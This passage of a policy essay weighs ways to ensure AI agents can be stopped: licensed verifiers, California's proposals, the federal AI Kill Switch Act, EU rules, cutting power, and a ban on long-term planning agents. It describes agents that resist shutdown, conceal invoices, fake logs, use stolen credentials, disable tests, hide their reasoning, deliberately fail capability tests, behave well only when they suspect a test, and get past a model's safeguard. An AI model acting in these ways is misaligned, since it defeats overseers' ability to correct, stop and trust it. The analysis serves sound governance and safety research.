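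The scheme's reach beyond the biggest developers is unclear. The governor's office writes of standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the scheme covers all AI companies, a verifier might examine the purchasing agent as the hospital uses it, including its harness and permissions. If it covers only major developers, the verifier would examine the rented model, and the hospital would have no assurance that the result still held in the vendor's harness.

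The recommendations closest to corrigibility concern shutdown. Companies would need "verified" protocols for shutting down their models, and CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can do it. Both requirements concern the developer's ability to stop a model, so a developer could satisfy a verifier by cutting the power to a rack of servers, whether or not the model is disposed to accept shutdown.

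The state could write a stricter standard that requires the verifier to give the model advance notice of a shutdown and some means of delaying it, then record whether the model uses them. The verifier would also have to watch what the model does before anyone announces a shutdown, since Holtman's factory agent lobbied before anyone pressed the button. Verifiers with access throughout training could look for such behaviour in many situations, whereas a single demonstration would probably miss it.

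Reports of real incidents would help verifiers decide what to test. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend disclosure to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). If a company reported that an agent had disabled a spending control, every verifier could then test for that behavior.

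None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and legislators could not propose new bills before 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, he named incident reporting and shutdown authority as the things to put into law and did not mention verifiers. Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. He and Hadfield had proposed registering AI models in 2023.

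### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

A vendor that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. If one firm plants overpayments in its tests and another only asks the agent to stop, the second firm's test is cheaper and the vendor is more likely to pass it. Strict firms might then lose customers until they copied the lenient ones. Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies will keep working with them.

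Hadfield accepts that verifiers would want to please their customers, and sees this as partly good because it would push them to make regulation less burdensome. But she argues that a verifier would lose its whole business if the government found that it had failed to achieve the required outcome, and that rival verifiers would have a reason to expose the failure. Public regulators have weaknesses too, she adds, such as officials who hope for jobs in the industry and budgets too small for their workload. She claims that companies would probably be no more able to capture private verifiers than public regulators, and perhaps less able.

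The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the government is likely enough to catch it. Suppose a strict verifier earns $10 million a year, and a lenient one attracts enough extra customers to earn $16 million a year until it loses its licence. Over ten years the strict firm earns $100 million. If the government has a 5% chance each year of catching the lenient firm, that firm earns about $128 million on average, so leniency is more profitable. At 20% the lenient firm earns about $71 million, and the break-even point is about 11%.

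For car accidents, officials could probably do better than that, because accidents are common and hard to hide. Resistance to stop orders may be rare and easy to hide. Suppose four verifiers each cover agents at 50 hospitals, and each hospital gives one stop order a week, so each verifier's agents receive 2,600 orders a year. Say that agents checked by a careful verifier resist one order in 10,000, and those checked by a lenient verifier resist five times as many. The lenient verifier has about a 27% chance of a year with no incidents, and the careful one has about a 23% chance of at least one. Officials who compared one year's records could easily punish the wrong firm. In practice the comparison would be even less reliable, because an agent that successfully hides an invoice prevents the stop order and leaves no incident to count.

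This weakens Hadfield's argument that a government can judge results even when it doesn't know the right way to achieve them. Officials would probably have to test verifiers of corrigibility directly. They could train some agents to hide invoices or delay stopping when told to, mix these with ordinary agents, and count how many each verifier catches. Officials would learn more from a few hundred such trials than from years of hospital records. But the trials would show only whether a verifier finds the kinds of resistance officials had thought to build in, and building them would take considerable expertise.

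California's recommendations include other safeguards against leniency, such as letting the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lacks independence or technical expertise. Independence and expertise are easier to judge than results, but a firm with both could still use a test that an agent resisting correction would pass. Requiring verifiers to give the state their unredacted findings would help more. Hadfield wants vendors to be able to take their data to another verifier, which keeps the market competitive but also lets a vendor leave the firm that caught its agent hiding invoices. The vendor gains little by leaving if that firm has already reported the finding to the state.

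The recommendation that addresses the problem most directly is that California consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. Companies would presumably still pay, since another recommendation would add a surcharge to their auditor fees, but they could no longer reward a lenient verifier with more work. Assignment would also remove the competition for customers that Hadfield relies on to attract investment and improve the tests. Officials could restore some competition by giving more assignments to the verifiers that catch more of the planted agents. Verifiers would then compete to find resistance, though they would be closer to government contractors than to firms in Hadfield's market.

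Both arrangements need spare verifiers. Hadfield considers the threat to revoke a licence credible because other licensed firms could take over the work. If only three firms tested corrigibility and the state closed one, the other two might have to take on a third of the industry's agents, each with an unfamiliar harness. Officials who expected months of delay might let a poor verifier stay in business.

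## The case for a legal duty and power to stop agents

A verifier or a government agency can pass an agent that later resists correction. Some lawmakers and scholars therefore want the law to ensure that people can stop an agent, whatever its disposition. Companies would have a duty to maintain a working way to stop their agents, and a public official would have the power to make them use it.

Such a stop would help the hospitals whose purchasing agents passed 300 trials and still resisted about 100 stop orders a year. Suppose each hospital's bank can also freeze its agent's account, and the freeze fails one time in fifty. If the freeze is no more likely to fail when an agent resists, the agent could still pay after about two of those 100 orders. It may be more likely to fail, because an agent that resists an order may also have looked for another way to pay. But even if the freeze failed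 ten times as often against such agents, they could still pay after only about 20 of the orders.

Perez gives a technical reason to expect outside controls to work. A model only produces output. To send an email, it writes a request, and a program that holds the account's password carries it out. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. Telling the model to accept shutdown is less reliable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, most models resisted more often when the researchers moved this instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

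Outside controls work only while people control every account the agent can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials they had found on their own.

### What a stop needs besides a switch

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a purely technical problem. His theory has four dimensions. Technical affordances are what people can interrupt, where, how fast and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may stop what, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts. For example, it determines whether a nurse who notices the wrong saline can have the purchasing agent paused or must first convince the finance director.

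A stop switch may not be enough, because people may fail to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, but the riders in February already had a working switch. OpenAI's staff also had one on 27 June, when they let the ExploitGym run continue. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company's goal since then is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues",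 which would remove the human hesitation but make the stop depend on an automated judgement.

The escalator is the simplest of Perez's four paradigms because anyone can see the danger and stopping is generally safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so trained operators must shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others, so passengers, drivers and controllers must coordinate. Agentic AI can present all these difficulties at once. Control is also divided among the developer, the vendor, the customer and the cloud provider, and the agent may act to get around the stop.

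Perez also examined how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, under a protocol he fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, since someone had a practical way to intervene but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical.

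The data therefore support a duty to build a stop into agents more strongly than a power to order a stop. The data are rough because the database contains only what people noticed and reported, and because two language models can make the same mistake. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, but this may only mean that people notice a crashed vehicle sooner than a biased score.

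Seven of the governance instruments in his survey have binding stop requirements, but even these do not fully explain how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. He proposes a duty to maintain a stop at every site where someone can halt an agentic system, and an emergency power that extends to the computing infrastructure. He would also give public authorities and independent evaluators access to the evidence. Because any stop can fail, he would add backup channels and plans to contain and repair the damage.

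### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would create both a duty and a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The details here follow the text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July.

The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
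2. It offers the technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The developer of the hospital's model would very likely be covered. The hospital would not be covered, nor would the vendor unless it was very large, even though the two of them control the harness and the accounts.

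A covered company would have to be able to stop running the model, revoke users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The power to suspend one account matters most to the hospital, because the developer could then cut off a faulty purchasing agent without cutting off every other customer. The Department would also have to consider requiring finer controls, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. But the text does not require a company to prove that its controls work before an emergency, and the Department's published shutdown standards would be voluntary.

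The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
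- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Sabotaging a shutdown and hiding from a monitor are failures of corrigibility, and the bill sets no minimum harm for either. If the purchasing agent hid a $200 overpayment from the hospital's payment monitor, that would probably count, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after learning of it. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a national shutdown over $200 should not be upheld on review. Developers could still have to file a very large number of reports.

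The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This lets laboratories provoke resistance without reporting every trial, but it leaves unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would be covered. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of a structured test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to that attack, so the sponsors should clarify in the text whether the exclusion applies to it.

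Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The Department would verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The text gives no date or condition for ending an order.

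Under the bill, an ordinary violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and a violation of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that only just qualifies earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the smaller fine could hurt it badly. But a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might prefer to pay $20 million a day and keep running. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

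Supporters say a stop duty would also help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. He argues that companies that can shut down their agents will be able to deploy them in higher-stakes markets. A hospital, for example, might well refuse an agent it could not stop.

Opponents argue that the switch itself is dangerous. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this view to its extreme. One real risk is that attackers could seize the switch. Perez describes malware, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, that attackers built to reprogram its safety controllers. Someone who took over a developer's stop controls could halt purchasing at hundreds of hospitals at once. But much of this risk exists without the bill, because developers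 can already cut off their customers. The better response is to protect the controls.

Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI by early October 2026, according to Perez. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Stop rules in Europe and California

The European Union has already passed a law requiring that high-risk AI systems can be stopped, though its rules for these systems do not yet apply. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a stop that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must build the stop, and the organisation using the system must arrange for a person to oversee the system. Under Article 26(5), that organisation must also suspend the system if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents certain risks. Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when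 the system may restart. A purchasing agent may also fall outside the high-risk category, in which case these rules would not cover it.

Article 14 also relies on a person who may not be paying attention. People lose concentration when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. Perez cites a study in which Ben Green examined forty-one policies on human oversight and concluded that they legitimise algorithmic systems by relying on checks that people cannot perform. Even with a good stop button, a head of purchasing who has watched the agent place 400 correct orders may not look closely at the next one.

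California came close to enacting a stop duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. CalMatters reports that the bill would also have required outside audits and clarified legal liability, and that several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, was a compromise that relied on disclosure. He changed his mind about a kill switch after the attacks of summer 2026. His September order sought proposals for one whose effectiveness an independent verifier would continually check, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

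The state's November report also proposes an emergency power. According to UA.News, officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

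The power to stop agents would be a backup for when the developer fails to act. CalMatters says it would be used when companies refuse to contain a system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that it would also apply when a company cannot contain one.

An agent that hid a $200 overpayment could meet the federal bill's definition of an incident but would fall far short of California's proposed trigger, a catastrophic threat. The federal bill is therefore better at catching early signs of resistance, while California's proposal gives developers more protection from an order over something trivial.

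California's proposal may also do more to check that a stop works. According to Al Bayan, developers would plan with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would regularly test these procedures to make sure that advanced models cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The tests could give some evidence of a model's corrigibility as well as its developer's ability to stop it. Al Bayan's report concedes, however, that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

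### Why cutting the power is slow and uncertain

If a company cannot or will not stop its model, officials might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and legally.

Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, each of which can fail:

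1. The developer or the company using the agent monitors it. This fails if the agent conceals what it is doing or nobody watches closely enough.
2. The company, or its cloud provider, disconnects the agent or revokes its credentials. The agent may have others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on computers it does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time.
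5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the facility. They must reach many private parties, and one missed connection can defeat the attempt.
6. A utility cuts the power. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the agent may be using computers abroad.

In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

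The paper describes a scenario in which several steps could fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no operational control over the firm's version.

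The AI Kill Switch Act would probably do little here. The mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn enough to be covered, and the developer could receive an order but would be unable to carry it out. Perez's emergency power over infrastructure would be more useful, because it could reach the data centre directly. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism is a little harsh on the bill, which would make the largest companies maintain controls over their own systems, but it is fair as it applies to other companies.

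Their finding matters less for ordinary agents. The hospital's model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can stop it without cutting the power. At the other extreme, Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A power cut would be most useful between these cases, against a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that officials can identify.

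### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it for bad reasons. The best recent test of this worry is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order is unpublished, so much of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were versions of the same model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with automatic filters, called classifiers, that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Perez, the government argued that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. This was a serious concern if the bypass gave the public abilities that Anthropic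 had reserved for selected users. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to an Axios report cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

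Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government allowed access to return in stages. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The new classifier gives both sides some support, since Anthropic had something to fix but might have been able to fix it without taking the model away from everyone.

Several commentators concluded that the government needs clearer powers. Lieu's office described the use of export law as awkward, and Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw further evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed. The order was also part of a wider pattern of executive discretion. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already criticised an executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, for seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and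 accountability. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported in October that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and a company would find it hard to challenge an order made under it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by adding a public trigger, a report to Congress and a route to court. It probably would not have authorised the June order, because a user who defeats a model's safeguards does not fit any of its four kinds of incident. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and the Hugging Face attack, but it would need another trigger to address both. The bill also does not stop the government from using export law. An administration that wanted to avoid reporting to Congress could issue the same kind of order again, unless Congress made the new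 procedure the only way to order an emergency stop.

Even a fair procedure will produce unnecessary stops. Suppose shutting down a model for a week would cost its users $200 million, and leaving it running carries a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so officials should stop the model, although 19 out of 20 such orders will turn out to be unnecessary. If the law required a full hearing first, the damage could happen before officials acted. California's "compelling evidence" standard might rule out the order, depending on whether officials and courts treat a 5% chance as a serious risk.

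For the same reason, the rules for lifting an order matter as much as those for issuing one. If an investigation lowers the estimated chance of damage to below 2%, another week's shutdown costs more than it is expected to save. California's proposal would end a shutdown once the imminent danger had passed. Under the federal bill, the company would have to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it, or go to court.

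### Stopping the purchasing agent

Suppose the finance director finds at 10:00 on a Tuesday that the agent has been ordering from a fraudulent supplier. It sent the supplier $8,000 at 9:58, has emailed two further orders and has scheduled another payment for noon. Several people can stop part of what follows:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director tells the agent to stop | Everything the agent still controls, if it obeys | All its work, if it resists |
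| The developer suspends the vendor's account | The model's decisions, for every hospital the vendor serves | The noon payment, if the harness can send it without the model |
| The vendor shuts down the harness | New actions through the harness | Orders that suppliers have already received |
| The hospital revokes the agent's passwords | New emails and access to stock records | Payments through the bank |
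| The bank freezes the account | The noon payment | The $8,000 already sent |

None of these actions brings back the $8,000. The bank may be able to recover it, but that separate process can fail even if every stop works. The hospital would also have to cancel the two orders one by one. Perez writes that, in general, halting an agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them.

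The speed of the switch may matter less than how soon somebody uses it. If the agent spends its $50,000 a week evenly over five eight-hour days, it spends $1,250 an hour. Cutting the time a stop takes from an hour to a minute would save about $1,230, while noticing the fraud a day earlier would save up to $10,000. The bank could also hold every payment for 24 hours, so that a stop caught the previous day's payments too. An agent trying to resist a stop might spend the whole week's allowance at once. The spending cap and the hold would then protect the hospital better than a quick switch.

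Stopping the agent can do harm too. If it has cancelled a saline order and not yet placed the replacement, a sudden halt could leave a ward short. The hospital needs a list of suppliers that does not depend on the agent and a member of staff who can take over the open orders. A regulator could require both as part of the "safe state" that Article 14 leaves undefined.

The people who can stop the agent also need a way to prove who they are. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A fraudulent supplier could use the same trick to disable the purchasing agent and destroy the record of its payments. The harness should authenticate stop orders and keep a log that the agent cannot delete.

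A duty to stop the agent protects the hospital least if the agent hides what it is doing. If it concealed the fraudulent invoices for twelve weeks, it could spend up to $600,000 before the finance director had any reason to call the bank.

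## The case for forbidding agents that cannot be safely tested

Approval agencies, licensed verifiers and stop powers all rely on someone finding out that an agent resists correction. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can find this out safely for one class of agent, and that governments should forbid developers to build the most capable agents of that class. The five authors include Hadfield, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

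The class is "long-term planning agents". In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, lead author Michael Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. His main example is an agent built by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for good results and learns to act in ways that earn more reward.

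The argument has five steps:

1. A capable enough long-term planner can gain by escaping human control, because people might otherwise interrupt its plan.
2. If failing a test would keep it out of use, it can also gain by passing, whatever it would do later.
3. A test that offers no real chance to escape is uninformative, because the agent may realise this and behave well.
4. A test that does offer a real chance is dangerous, because the agent may take it.
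5. Developers should therefore not build such agents until someone finds another way to show that they are safe.

The purchasing agent faces a mild version of this dilemma. If testers plant an overpayment in a dummy bank account, the agent may notice that no supplier answers its emails, and report the overpayment only because it suspects a test. If they use the real account, the agent can misspend $50,000. A hospital could survive that loss, but a more capable agent's escape might be irreversible. Testers can also give an agent a real chance to misbehave by mistake, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym.

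### Why an agent would want to pass

Cohen's reasons come from an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The three authors assume an agent that understands the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. They also assume that it can't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would increase its reward, and that it can experiment with the signal at little loss. Cohen thinks a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take over the infrastructure it depends on, if some course of action would let it, and set its reward to the maximum.

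From then on, the agent's main incentive would be to prevent interruptions to its reward. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone cuts off the reward, the agent can expect about 100 years of reward. Halving that risk would give it about 200 years, so it would always benefit from having more resources and fewer people able to interfere.

The conclusion depends on the argument's assumptions. Cohen told the interviewer that the argument does not show which agents companies are likely to build, and LawZero's profile of his work, *Michael Cohen*, says he mostly looks for designs that violate the assumptions. In one of these, "Boxed Myopic AI", the agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. It would have no reason to pass a test today in order to misbehave next month. It would also work poorly as a purchasing agent, because emailing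 a supplier would end its task.

### Whether the argument covers language models

Most agents on sale use language models, which developers first train to imitate human text and then adjust by reinforcement learning. In 2024 Cohen called these models an "unholy hybrid" and said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones. He would exempt pure imitators from the ban. He reasoned that a perfect imitation of a human purchasing officer would buy about as well as the officer, however much computation went into it. He conceded that a model might need more than human understanding to imitate people well, and that retraining it to pursue a goal might let it use that understanding.

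A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), is less reassuring. It points out that even a system that only imitates people could outdo them by running many copies of itself that exchange information quickly. If such a system had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation, it could be a serious danger.

The evidence since 2024 also makes a blanket exemption for language models hard to defend. The Hugging Face attackers, most of them running on a language model trained for persistence, were apparently trying to cheat their scorer. That is close to tampering with a reward, though far from seizing infrastructure to protect it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) recounts that OpenAI's o3 model "solved" a hard coding task by disabling the tests. When trainers penalised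 it for showing deceptive reasoning, it learned to hide the reasoning and kept the behaviour. Researchers are also trying to make language-model agents plan better over long periods, and *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) warns that this may help the agents exploit weaknesses in the models that score them.

This suggests that an exemption should depend on how much goal-directed training a model has had, which a regulator would have to learn from the developer. It does not show that today's agents meet all of Cohen's assumptions.

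### Tests that the agent takes for real

The dilemma leaves out a test that is harmless but convincing. Cohen accepts that such a test would work on any agent it fooled. He objects that it would stop working as soon as one agent saw through it, and that years of published successes with earlier agents would then provide no assurance about that agent.

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to analyze safety testing. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real jobs only if it never writes insecure code in a test. The assistant may be misaligned, with the goal of writing insecure code on real jobs. If it can always tell a test from a job, it passes every test and sabotages every job. If it can never tell them apart, its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. That gives it a 37% chance of being released, after which it sabotages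 about ten of the 10,000 jobs.

That is a large improvement, but the tests are better at limiting damage than at revealing whether the assistant is misaligned. If the company initially saw a 50% chance that the assistant was misaligned, it should still put the chance at about 27% after a perfect result.

Tests can again fail to expose an unsafe agent if it occasionally sees something that could appear only in real use, since its best strategy may be to behave well until then. Osogami gives the simple example of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time it will be in use. Suppose the purchasing agent can recognise 1% of real stop orders as certainly real, perhaps because they mention an event that happened after the tests. If it gains only by resisting real orders, and one resisted test would keep it off the market, Kovařík and colleagues' model implies that about 100 tests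 are enough to make it obey every order it is unsure about. Even 30,000 tests would reveal nothing more, and the agent would still resist the orders it recognised as real, about 100 a year across the 200 hospitals in the earlier example.

Testers could try small but real temptations, such as a live bank account holding $500. Because the account is real, the agent has no fake to detect, and the hospital can afford to lose the money. But an agent that plans over months might pass up $500 to gain control of $50,000 a week, so good behaviour with the small account is weak evidence that it would behave well with the large one.

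Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and consider the evidence that testing must eventually fail "far from conclusive". More capable AI may help testers build realistic tests as well as help agents spot them. This is the best published reply to Cohen, and it leaves his third step an unproven forecast. It doesn't fully answer him, because an agent that recognizes a test can get the same passing result as one that believes the situation is real. A regulator might not learn that its tests had stopped working until after an agent was released.

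### Evidence from inside the agent

Testers can get evidence from a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and probing the internals gets round two limits of testing behaviour alone. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot determine whether it is safe if their tests hardly ever create the conditions in which it misbehaves. If one test in 10,000 would create those conditions, 300 tests have a 97% chance of missing them. The paper also uses cryptography to show that some unsafe models would look safe to any such tester who had limited computing power and lacked a secret key.

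That would break the dilemma, because a probe might detect an intention to escape without giving the agent an opportunity. But it requires a probe that works, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced agent might learn to make its internals less informative too. Training could have the same effect even if the agent doesn't plan it. If developers penalise whatever the probe flags, they may get a model that has the same aims but is flagged less often, much as o3 learned to hide its reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues add that inspection may still be harder to fool than a standard benchmark.

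A proof about an agent's design would not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it would help only if the trained system followed the design. Cohen says regulators should relax the ban once theory or inspection can show that a planner is safe. The ban therefore puts the burden of finding such evidence on the people who want to build the agent.

### Drawing and enforcing the line

Cohen and colleagues want regulators to start with a list of dangerous capabilities, such as those an agent would need to escape control. Regulators would then estimate what resources and training methods could produce these capabilities, require developers to report both, and forbid them from building systems above the estimated threshold. A system would count as "dangerously capable" if its training had used enough resources for it to have those capabilities, even if no one had seen it use them. They also want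 strict controls on the resources, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked.

A strategic agent can deliberately do badly on tests of its capabilities. As Kovařík and colleagues note, such tests can show that it has at least a certain ability, but not that it lacks a greater one. Measuring resources avoids this problem, because the amount of computation used to train the agent doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test.

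The threshold for forbidding an agent is far from settled. Osogami observes that Cohen and colleagues give no figure for sufficient resources. In the interview Cohen suggested "10 to the 20 something" operations, or perhaps "10 to the 30 something". Depending on which figure is used, the ban could cover nearly every large model or none. He called the measure crude and accepted that it would stop some harmless agents. The EU already uses a figure of 10²⁵ operations, but only to decide which general-purpose models are presumed to need extra duties, so an error in that figure would give a developer extra paperwork rather than keep its product off the market.

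A resource line can also miss dangerous agents. Osogami points out that many operators may run the same agent at once, each with some chance that it finds a harmful shortcut. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per run, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 runs will find one, yet these runs add nothing to the computation counted for training. Retraining an imitator to pursue long-term goals might also need little computation. The line should therefore count all the computation used to train a system, including the original model's, but this would not address the risk from parallel runs. Osogami proposes limiting how long an agent may act alone, and such limits could apply to agents below the line.

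Enforcing a ban would require more than honest reports. The Senate's testing bill would give officials much of the information that Cohen and colleagues want reported, but it contains no ban. A national ban would leave foreign developers free to continue. Cohen suggests restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties with ways to verify compliance. He admits that a full ban may not be politically possible for now and would accept more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime.

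Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle to defend acting early. They say that when a possible harm is extreme and nobody can estimate its likelihood, developers should not run experiments that risk causing it. One objection is that a ban could also lead to large losses, for example in medical research, and these are just as hard to estimate. Their answer is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help researchers, or check an agent's proposed actions and block those with too high a risk of harm. The Scientist AI is still a research plan, so a government that banned capable planners today could not count on having a substitute.

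Two of the co-authors have since written about governing agents that companies are free to sell. Hadfield proposes licensed verifiers. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents visible and to settle who is liable for them. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. These proposals are compatible with a ban, since they deal mostly with agents it wouldn't cover.

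### What a certificate could claim

A certificate for an agent below the line could report what testers saw. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that behavioural tests can bound how well a model complies under the conditions tested, but do not measure its behaviour outside them. The purchasing agent's certificate might state that the agent obeyed all 300 stop orders it was given in a named harness with a dummy bank account. It should also give the certifier's reasons for thinking the agent could not tell the account was a dummy, and it should not call the agent corrigible without qualification.

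For a planner above the line, Cohen's argument means that a certifier should refuse a certificate based on tests, however many the agent has passed. The certifier therefore needs a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for agents that nobody can safely test. Even if the hospital's own software did not change, the developer might replace the rented model with one above the line. The vendor could not then restore the certificate by repeating the 300 trials, and the hospital would have to stay on the old model or go back to ordering saline itself.

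## The case against a new certifying regime

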